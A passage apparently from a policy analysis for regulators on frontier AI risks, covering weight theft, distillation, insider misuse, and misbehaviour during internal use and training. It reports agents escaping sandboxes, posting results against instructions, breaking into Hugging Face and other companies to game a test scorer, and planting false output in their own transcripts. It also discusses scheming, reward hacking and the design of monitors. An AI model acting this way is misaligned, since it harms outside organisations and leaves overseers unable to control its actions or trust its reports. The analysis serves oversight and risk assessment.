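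A company with a popular product may have to choose between serving its best model widely and protecting it against the strongest states. RAND saw a need for more research before companies could run production models at SL5, and Thiergart said in her talk that it was an open question whether companies could keep answering users' requests at that level at all.

### Where developers stand

A regulator should distinguish a developer's published commitments on weight security from evidence that its protections work. The commitments describe what the company intends, and they give a regulator something to hold it to. Bengio and colleagues found that these commitments vary from developer to developer. In 2024, RAND observed that companies often promised security against a type of attacker without setting out concrete plans for stopping it.

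The other kind is informed guesswork. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier AI companies were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. She is well placed to guess because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to these companies. But she stressed that nobody states this publicly, and she did not describe a method or name the companies at each level. Her estimate is well over a year old, and a determined company could have improved a lot since.

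The estimate may have been generous, because Thiergart said in the same talk that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected companies to scale this back. RAND's benchmark for SL2 has companies store weights only on servers, so a company with weights on laptops would miss that measure. RAND lets companies reach the same goal by other means, so this alone would not show that the company falls short of SL2, but a regulator can ask where weights are stored and check the answer.

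If Thiergart was roughly right, leading companies in 2025 could probably resist ordinary criminals but were still working on defences against their own insiders. She said herself that they could not withstand an operation by a state that made them a priority.

### The record of thefts

According to Bengio and colleagues, no theft of a frontier model's weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites news stories about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

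On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, asked the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights, and for details of the security meant to stop them. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story machine-translated into French by the agency, that the companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Alper also writes that few cases of weight theft are known. This is less precise than the statement by Bengio and colleagues, but the story describes no case, so it gives little reason to think that a new one has come to light.

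How reassuring is a clean record? It depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let p be the probability that a regulator gives to a theft having happened before it looks at the record, and d the chance that such a theft would be public by now. If the regulator then finds no public case, its estimate should fall to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a regulator starts with an illustrative estimate of 20% and nine thefts in ten become known (d = 0.9), a clean record lowers the estimate to about 2%. If only one in ten becomes known (d = 0.1), the estimate stays at about 18%, and the regulator has learned almost nothing from the record.

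For thieves who want money or attention, d is probably high, because they may offer the weights for sale or post them online, where other people will notice. It is probably low for states. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company may not detect a theft, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet unless a law makes it report. The clean record is therefore decent evidence that nobody has posted a leading company's closed weights online, but it does little to show that no intelligence agency has a copy.

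Three US agencies reported in September 2026 that Chinese AI companies have gone to great lengths to copy American models through the models' public services. A company that already had the weights would have much less reason to copy them this way, so the campaigns are modest evidence that these companies lacked the weights. They do not show whether a Chinese intelligence agency has some weights and has chosen not to share them.

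The past may also be a poor guide to the risk of theft because model weights are becoming more valuable. If Thiergart and colleagues are right about automated research, a state that had better uses for its best hackers in 2024 than stealing weights may not have better uses for them in 2028.

### Copying a model through its public service

According to Alper, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases in which Chinese companies distilled their models, which means training their own models on the outputs. The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI).

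The agencies report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies spread the requests over many accounts and used a grey market of intermediaries to hide their origin. The agencies regard distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

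Two details in the advisory are odd. They don't undermine its general finding, but a regulator should not treat every line as settled. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only that August. Later versions of the DeepSeek models might explain this. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published.

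Access controls apply to this route because the abilities leave through the developer's own service. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and for single subscriptions with the traffic of a whole company. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that the agencies want stronger identity checks, and that providers can quietly send suspected operators to a less capable model. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspects receive, but a legitimate customer whom the provider wrongly suspected would then get worse answers without knowing it.

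These defences reduce distillation but don't end it. Claude Fable 5's classifiers flag distillation requests, but the agencies report that Moonshot still extracted significant amounts of data from the model to train Kimi K3. Anthropic may have blocked much more than got through, but the advisory gives no figure for the amount blocked. Restricting a model to a few vetted partners should work better, because a distiller cannot then spread its requests across many anonymous accounts.

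In the regulator's sum, distillation belongs mostly with outside misuse (R1), and a developer can fairly claim credit for controls that limit it. RAND's framework counts distillation among its 38 vectors for weight theft, but its SL3 measures include a deployment safeguard, a cap on the number of queries from any one set of credentials. A distiller gets less than a thief does. It needs its own model and computing power, and it copies only the abilities that show up in the answers it collects. But it chooses which answers to train on, so it can leave out the refusals.

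The abilities that one company copies from a guarded service may then end up in weights that anyone can download. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published in November, finds that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It also finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy.

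### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Attackers can also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report from July, applies the 2024 method to these insights, which are techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It identifies 44 attack vectors and proposes five security levels, matched to the same five grades of attacker.

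Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are small and scattered. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and someone can pass one on in a brief conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of terabytes of weights by months would not delay the theft of a few lines of code. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

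Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle is compartmentalisation, which means that few people should know the whole of an important technique and each person should know only what their job requires. The lower levels mostly extend ordinary company practice. The upper levels could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work and travel, all of which would slow the research that produces these techniques.

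Someone who obtains an insight still needs data, chips and time to build a working model, so the immediate danger is smaller than with stolen weights. But the loss may last longer, because a good technique can improve every model that the recipient builds afterwards. Deployment safeguards do not affect these risks. Publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal how the developer made it, since most open-weight developers keep their training code and data private.

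### Open weights

RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies of a model's weights once the developer has published them. Thieves have no reason to steal weights they can download for free. No other release mode removes the reason for keeping weights secret, so that reason still applies when a developer limits a model to vetted partners or internal use.

Even if a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the case for securing them during training and testing is as strong as for any closed model. The developer may find in testing that the model is too dangerous to publish, or may want to release it in stages to larger and larger groups. A theft or leak would irreversibly remove the options of withholding the model or staging its release.

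A developer that has published some weights may still hold unpublished ones, such as those of a larger model from the same family, a helpful-only version, or an earlier version that still has hazardous abilities the developer later removed. Each of these needs protection from theft.

The value of a stolen model also depends on what other companies have released openly. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. On that estimate, stealing a leading model gains a thief less than a year over waiting to download an open equivalent. A developer could reasonably argue that an ageing model needs less protection as open ones catch up. But benchmarks measure general ability, and a model with a small overall lead can be well ahead in one dangerous field. A company's unreleased models may also be further ahead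 than the models compared.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, people who download them still need to know that nobody has altered them. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models. When triggered, the altered model disclosed a project's login credentials. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures, which let users confirm that a file matches the original. The developer no longer has any reason to keep the weights secret, but it must still protect its signing keys and master copy against tampering.

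## Judging the risk from use inside the company

A company's own use of its model creates two risks even if nobody steals the weights. Staff may misuse the model (R3 in the regulator's sum), or the model may act against the company's intentions while carrying out a task (R4). The public evidence is stronger for R4, because several companies documented misbehaviour by their models in 2026. The case for worrying about insiders still rests mostly on reasoning about what they could do.

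### How internal use differs from public use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, is the fullest analysis of internal use. It compares the models inside a company with its public products by how the systems differ, who has access to them, and what those people use them for. Stix and colleagues call their comparison of the systems speculative because outsiders could see very little of internal use when they wrote in April 2025.

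Employees may work with a version of the model that lacks the public version's safeguards. Stix and colleagues note that researchers routinely experiment with base models and helpful-only models, which companies keep from the public because users could misuse them. If someone builds an internal tool on a helpful-only model, everyone who uses the tool gets abilities that the company withholds from the public. Some companies also appear to let staff fine-tune their own variants, which can be hard to track.

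Companies also have weaker incentives to make an internal model safe. A company can lose customers and reputation if its public product gives dangerous help, but it risks less of either with an internal tool. Safeguards tend to make a model less capable, so staff who want the most useful tool may press for fewer of them. This argument is weaker for accidents that hurt the company itself. A company has strong reason to stop a model from deleting company files, but less reason to stop it from probing someone else's servers.

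A model used inside the company may have access to the code, data and computing clusters that produce its successor, while a customer's model usually works on the customer's own files. Stix and colleagues divide such permissions into reading (looking through the company's code, for example), writing (adding new code) and executing (running that code, or putting it into use without asking anyone). In the extreme case, a model could have all three permissions over its own weights, its training or the software that monitors it. Stix and colleagues knew of no public evidence about what companies allow, but companies have an obvious reason to allow more, because a model that does research by itself needs chips for its experiments, tools to analyse the results and an internet connection to read new papers.

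Staff may also leave a model to work alone for a long time. Models built for very long tasks can act for hours, days or even weeks without a person stepping in. Most safety controls judge one action at a time, blocking it if it is forbidden and asking the user if it is sensitive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that one of the company's unreleased long-task models could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable and arrive at an outcome that nobody would have approved.

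Few outsiders see how AI companies use their models internally. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. Stix and colleagues think that delay was commendably cautious, since the company used the time for safety research. But experienced outside testers and a varied public can't scrutinize a model that only employees can use, so the company may discover its faults only when something goes wrong at work. Competition could prolong internal use, since a company may not want its rivals to have a model that can do the work of AI researchers.

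Internal use has some advantages for safety as well. The company knows who each user is, can record everything the model writes, and can stop it without breaking a contract with a customer. By July 2026 OpenAI was monitoring its models' written reasoning in most internal use of its coding agents. A company with these powers could make R4 quite small, but only if it applies them to all of its internal work.

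### How much of the work models now do

A rough formula for the expected harm from misbehaviour over a year is

R4 ≈ n × r × (1 − c) × h

where n is the number of tasks the company gives to its models, r the share in which a model seriously oversteps, c the share of those that the company catches in time, and h the average harm from one it misses. Suppose a company hands over ten million tasks a year, one in 100,000 goes seriously wrong, and the company catches 95% of those. Then 100 tasks go wrong and five slip through. If the company gives its models ten times as much work and nothing else changes, 50 slip through. These figures are invented, but they show why a regulator should want to know how much work models do.

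Anthropic has published some figures relevant to n. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. A September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. For comparison, Stix and colleagues cite a report that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024.

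Anthropic's figures are self-reported, and the company used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. It also sells Claude, so it benefits when the figures make Claude look useful. The share of code written by a model measures volume more than responsibility, because an engineer may have specified every function and read every line. The figure for work that Claude leads is closer to what a regulator needs, but neither figure shows how much of the work a person checks before it takes effect.

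The average harm h may be rising along with n. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* accepts that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

### Misuse by staff and intruders

An employee with access to an unrestricted model could ask it for help that the public version would refuse. According to Stix and colleagues, the employee could also use a next-generation model for private ends before anyone outside the company knows it exists, or tamper with the data or tests for the next training run to plant a hidden loyalty that passes from each model to its successors. Thiergart and colleagues reported that nobody can yet reliably detect tampered training data.

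An intruder who takes over an employee's account could do many of the same things, or run hidden jobs on the company's chips. Unlike weight theft, this doesn't require moving a large amount of data out of the company, so a limit on outgoing data offers little protection.

The risk depends partly on how many people have access to the model. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 10% if 1,000 people have access and about 0.5% if 50 do.

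But a smaller group is also less accountable. Stix and colleagues expect little or no meaningful oversight in a company that shows its best model only to its leadership. Access rules would not restrain those leaders if they write the rules themselves. Stix and colleagues worry that a company whose models do research could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. It could then progress far beyond what governments know about, and whoever controlled the models could gather enough power to disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

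This scenario requires automated research to speed up progress a great deal, the company to keep its lead hidden, and someone in charge to want power and be able to turn technical ability into it. Each of these is uncertain, and a competitor a few months behind would make the lead much less useful. But outsiders can't check the size of the lead if the company releases nothing. A regulator could reasonably give the scenario a low probability and still count it heavily in R3, because the harm would be so large and so hard to undo.

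There is little public evidence of insiders misusing models. Stix and colleagues mention such misuse mostly in footnotes, as outside the scope of their report. The closest they come to a real example is a case involving a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. According to press reports that an xAI engineer seemed to confirm, the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok 3 at one point included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The example shows that someone with the right access can bias a model with a single sentence, without any training. Outsiders had a chance to notice because Grok 3 was a public product. Far fewer people would have that chance if an employee gave a similar instruction to an internal model.

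Other evidence is indirect. Employees have abused their access to other valuable things, as the Google engineer did with documents on chip design. But Anthropic's review of the gap in its biological-weapons filters found no clearly concerning misuse. This is mildly reassuring about how often people with access try something terrible, but most people on the affected platforms were presumably contractors rating answers, with no particular interest in weapons.

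A lack of public cases should not lower a regulator's estimate of R3 very much. The company holds the logs and has commercial reasons to deal with an offender quietly. Some misuse may also go unlogged, as it would have during the gap in Anthropic's filters.

### How a model could skew the company's research

Stix and colleagues describe two ways a model may come to pursue something its developer did not intend. Training may reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, or the model may behave well in training and then act differently in situations that training did not cover. Some researchers also expect models with long and difficult goals to adopt intermediate goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. This idea, called instrumental convergence, does not require the model to have feelings about power or survival.

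A scheming model covertly pursues unintended goals while appearing to comply. Stix and colleagues think scheming would be most dangerous in AI research. A company might have a model prepare training data for its successor, write the successor's tests and summarise the results. A scheming model could slightly bias its work on each task. The successor would inherit the effects and then do the same work for the next model, while fewer and fewer people understood the process well enough to spot a problem.

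The evidence for scheming is limited. Stix and colleagues report that experimenters have seen some incompetent forms of it in controlled settings. They add that consistent scheming would, by definition, be difficult to detect. A company would expect to find no scheming whether its models were honest or very good at hiding it, so the hypothesis is hard for a regulator to assess. One way to make progress is to look for cruder behaviour that a company would probably catch, such as cheating on tests, tampering with records or ignoring limits on a task.

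### What four companies' disclosures would look like side by side

Within three weeks in July and August 2026, four companies disclosed incidents of this cruder kind. Hugging Face was a victim, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were developers. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's post on its long-running model, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta has given far less detail.

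| Developer and model | When | Setting | Harm | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an unreleased long-running model | Before 20 July; no exact date given | Internal test on a public research benchmark | Published a research result against instructions | 20 July, by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: an unreleased research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 to 19 July | Internal cybersecurity test | Break-in at Hugging Face; loss of some private data and credentials | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
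| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal test model | From April | Cybersecurity tests with an outside partner | Break-ins at three organisations; loss of data and credentials | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1, according to unnamed sources | By early August | Cybersecurity test with the same partner | Break-in at another company | 6 August, after a press report |

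### The post on GitHub

OpenAI's long-running model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better way to adjust the pace of learning during training. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions, but this one spent about an hour finding a way around them.

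OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another organisation was testing on the same contest. The harm was slight because the contest is public and the technique is minor. If the technique had been more valuable, OpenAI would have suffered, without any theft, the kind of loss that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want to prevent.

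Public-facing safeguards would probably have done nothing here, because nobody asked for anything dangerous and a filter for weapons or cyberattacks would not catch a recipe for training a small model. The controls that mattered were the sandbox's isolation and the model's compliance with instructions.

OpenAI also saw misbehaviour outside formal tests, during limited use by its staff, and paused access to the model. It then built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier internal tasks, the monitor caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model logged in to other machines assigned to the employee it was working for, without good reason, and tried but failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. In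 another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. OpenAI does not say how many actions the monitor caught and missed, so a regulator could not use this account to estimate c.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The company ran the models with weaker safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to measure what they could do. The agents were meant to work separately, but they got around their isolation, set up an unauthorised message board, and looked for answers on other companies' systems.

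OpenAI reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later, after Hugging Face had announced a break-in. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July.

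OpenAI invited three outside investigators to study the agents' conduct. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days they worked at the company's premises on behalf of METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. In his own summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. He attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the unreleased model.

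The agents were trying to raise their scores. Many had already found the right answer by cheating, but they had read about the test online and concluded that the scoring program would reject an answer obtained that way. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack gained them nothing. Impossible tasks seem to have made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group.

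This is the best evidence so far that models can distort a company's research without any long-term plan. OpenAI runs such tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs. If the scorer accepts answers that agents found by cheating, the company will misjudge what the model can do. Agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, and Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false output that agents had deliberately planted. The trials the investigators saw were easy to notice, and agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. So the case gives much more reason to worry about unreliable test results than about scheming.

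OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products could have helped, and that it had not extended them to these tests. In an evaluation it built afterwards, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI also found that its current monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

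These claims are plausible, but there are reasons to discount them a little. OpenAI improved its monitor using what it had learned from the incident, so the monitor may do less well on new kinds of incident. The outside investigators did not assess the safeguards, because their agreement with OpenAI put these out of scope. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July.

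Even a hundredfold reduction in the rate of misbehaviour might not have been enough. A single agent found credentials for Hugging Face and worked out how to use them, and within hours hundreds of others were using its method. The formula for R4 treats each task as a separate chance of failure, so it underestimates the danger when agents can pass discoveries to one another. A company that wants to rely on a low rate of misbehaviour would also have to show that its agents can't communicate.

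The training that goes with the weights had some effect. Some agents read the message board and declined to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Others were easily swayed. One agent recognised that it had no authority to attack Hugging Face and paused, then carried on when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

People also missed chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had seen some of this behaviour during training in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. A regulator estimating c should therefore count only the misbehaviour that leads someone to act in time.

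### Anthropic's three incidents and Meta's

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied it.

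Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm when it extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malware that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and it used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal test model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

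Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since the models had a false belief about where they were and did what the exercise asked. That seems right for much of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because in all four of its runs it recognised that the target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 at first reasoned correctly that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation. The internal model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic hopes this reflects progress but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

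The models in these tests kept their safety training, so none was a helpful-only version. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses for public models, and it says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. This is probably true, but a filter that blocks cyberattacks would also have blocked much of the test, which was meant to measure how well the model could attack. The claim also covers only the generally available models, and vetted customers use Mythos 5 with some of its classifiers lifted.

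Monitoring is more useful here because it can alert a person without stopping the exercise. Anthropic accepts that watching the logs in real time or checking the internet connection before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Even when a developer has a good reason to run a test without filters, it is hard to think of a good reason not to monitor it.

Meta's case had a similar cause. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a model internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed people who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One of them said it had changed the other company's internal systems. Irregular told NPR (2026) that the incident was the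 same kind as Anthropic's, but Meta would not give more details about what its model did. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether any of Meta's public safeguards would have made a difference.

### From tests to everyday work

All the incidents in the table happened during tests, and in three of the four the model's task was to break into something. The developers had also weakened or removed safeguards in at least two of those three. The rate of misbehaviour in such tests is not a good estimate of the rate in ordinary office work, where few tasks call for an attack and most have a solution. Even in Anthropic's tests, break-ins at real organisations occurred in only about 0.004% of the runs it reviewed.

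But testing is part of what AI companies do with their models, and the damage to outsiders was real. A regulator can count that damage in R4 without deciding how well the tests resemble everyday work.

Public accounts of everyday use describe milder incidents. Bonifield (2026) reports that a Meta engineer used an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and that the agent posted a reply without being asked to. The advice was wrong, and for almost two hours employees had unauthorised access to company and user data. Meta said that nobody mishandled user data. A refusal or a filter would have helped little, because the question was legitimate and the answer was merely mistaken. The remedy would have been to require a person's approval before the agent posted, or to check its advice before anyone acted on it.

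It is hard to know how complete this record is. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but it found them only in late July, after another company's disclosure prompted it to look. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything. Meta confirmed its incident to Fortune (2026) on the day the press first reported it. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents or may not have searched its logs.

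## Judging the risk during training, and whether it grows with capability

Training is the last route in the regulator's sum (R5), and deployment safeguards have the least effect there because an unfinished model has no customers. Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot promptly stop or reverse. If this becomes more likely as models become more capable, the risks from both training and internal use (R4) will grow with each new model unless developers act to reduce them.

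### How training can do damage

During pre-training, a model only predicts text, so it has little opportunity to affect anything outside the computers it runs on. It has much more opportunity during reinforcement learning for agents. The developer gives the model a task, such as repairing a program, and tools, which may include a command line or a way to install software. The model repeatedly takes an action and sees the result, and a grader scores the final outcome. The commands run on real servers, and they can reach other people's machines if a server has internet access.

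Training can also turn a rare accident into a habit. Suppose a model takes an improper shortcut in one attempt out of 1,000, and the shortcut scores better than honest work. In a simple model of learning, each round of training multiplies the odds of taking the shortcut by

e^(ηΔ)

where Δ is the difference in score and η is how strongly training responds to it. If that factor is 2, the odds rise in ten rounds from 1:999 to 1,024:999, and the model now takes the shortcut in just over half its attempts. The figures are invented, but the mechanism is a familiar one called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without achieving what its developer wanted. The habit is then in the weights and stays with the model in internal use and after release.

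A large training run also gives unusual behaviour many chances to appear. A behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts will occur about ten times in ten million.

The safeguards that screen customers' requests are mostly missing during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. The main protection for outsiders is the sandbox the model works in, but sandboxes usually have some openings because agents need things from outside.

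One opening in OpenAI's training in May and June 2026 was Artifactory, an internally hosted package service through which models could install software. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments. One of the research models from these runs later drove the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had never intended to release these models publicly, so a rule that applied only on release would not have covered them.

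On 20 September an OpenAI model in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training in the second half of 2026, but the pauses differed considerably in scope.

| Company | What stopped | When | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A container service used for training, and some tool use by frontier models in research | From 20 July | Work resumed in stages |
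| OpenAI | RL training on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Yes |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI's August announcement gave no restart date |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Probably |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | From 20 September | Yes, on 1 October |
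| Anthropic | Pre-training of new frontier models | A six-week delay, reported by 1 December | Planned to last six weeks |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in July OpenAI first closed the container service, which runs programs in separate compartments, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

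OpenAI's August pause covered only some aspects of training, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, and OpenAI confirms that it did not halt all research. The pause applied to models intended for deployment. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so a pause with that scope would not, by itself, have stopped such a model's training. OpenAI's restrictions on research clusters partly filled this gap, but a regulator that hears of a pause should ask for a list of what continued.

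OpenAI used the time to strengthen its sandboxes and extend its monitoring. It had concentrated monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, which left out some other training and evaluation with tools. In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its full sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors.

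OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. An hour could therefore pass before anyone stops the model. This is much faster than noticing a break-in days later, but Claude Mythos 5's malware took only about an hour to run on 15 real systems.

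Anthropic's position changed during the same month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic thought it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations with outside partners and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) compared the decision with OpenAI's in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. A pause of several weeks suggests that Anthropic has since restarted those environments, but a regulator would want the company to confirm this and explain what it changed before restarting them.

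The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI set teams of its own agents to break out of their research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found and exploited unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. This let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and connect to the internet. They also exchanged messages with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

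OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. But it had already spent part of August hardening the same research systems, and its agents could still get out of them in September. The length of a pause is therefore weak evidence that a developer has solved the problem. It is more useful to know what the developer required before restarting and who checked that those requirements were met.

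Outside checks have been limited so far. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

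Anthropic's later delay was of a different kind. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company put off pre-training new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Delaying pre-training postpones a more capable model and gives people more time to prepare, but it does not by itself contain the models a company already has.

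All of these pauses were voluntary. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company in that position has a reason to restart as soon as it can justify doing so, so the quality of its justification matters.

### What a safety case for training would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long prepared safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define the term in relation to whether a system is safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training and fine-tuning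 as development.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL training run. OpenAI says this documentation should ideally meet the standard of a full safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make such a case for AI as rigorously as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings previously unseen behaviour.

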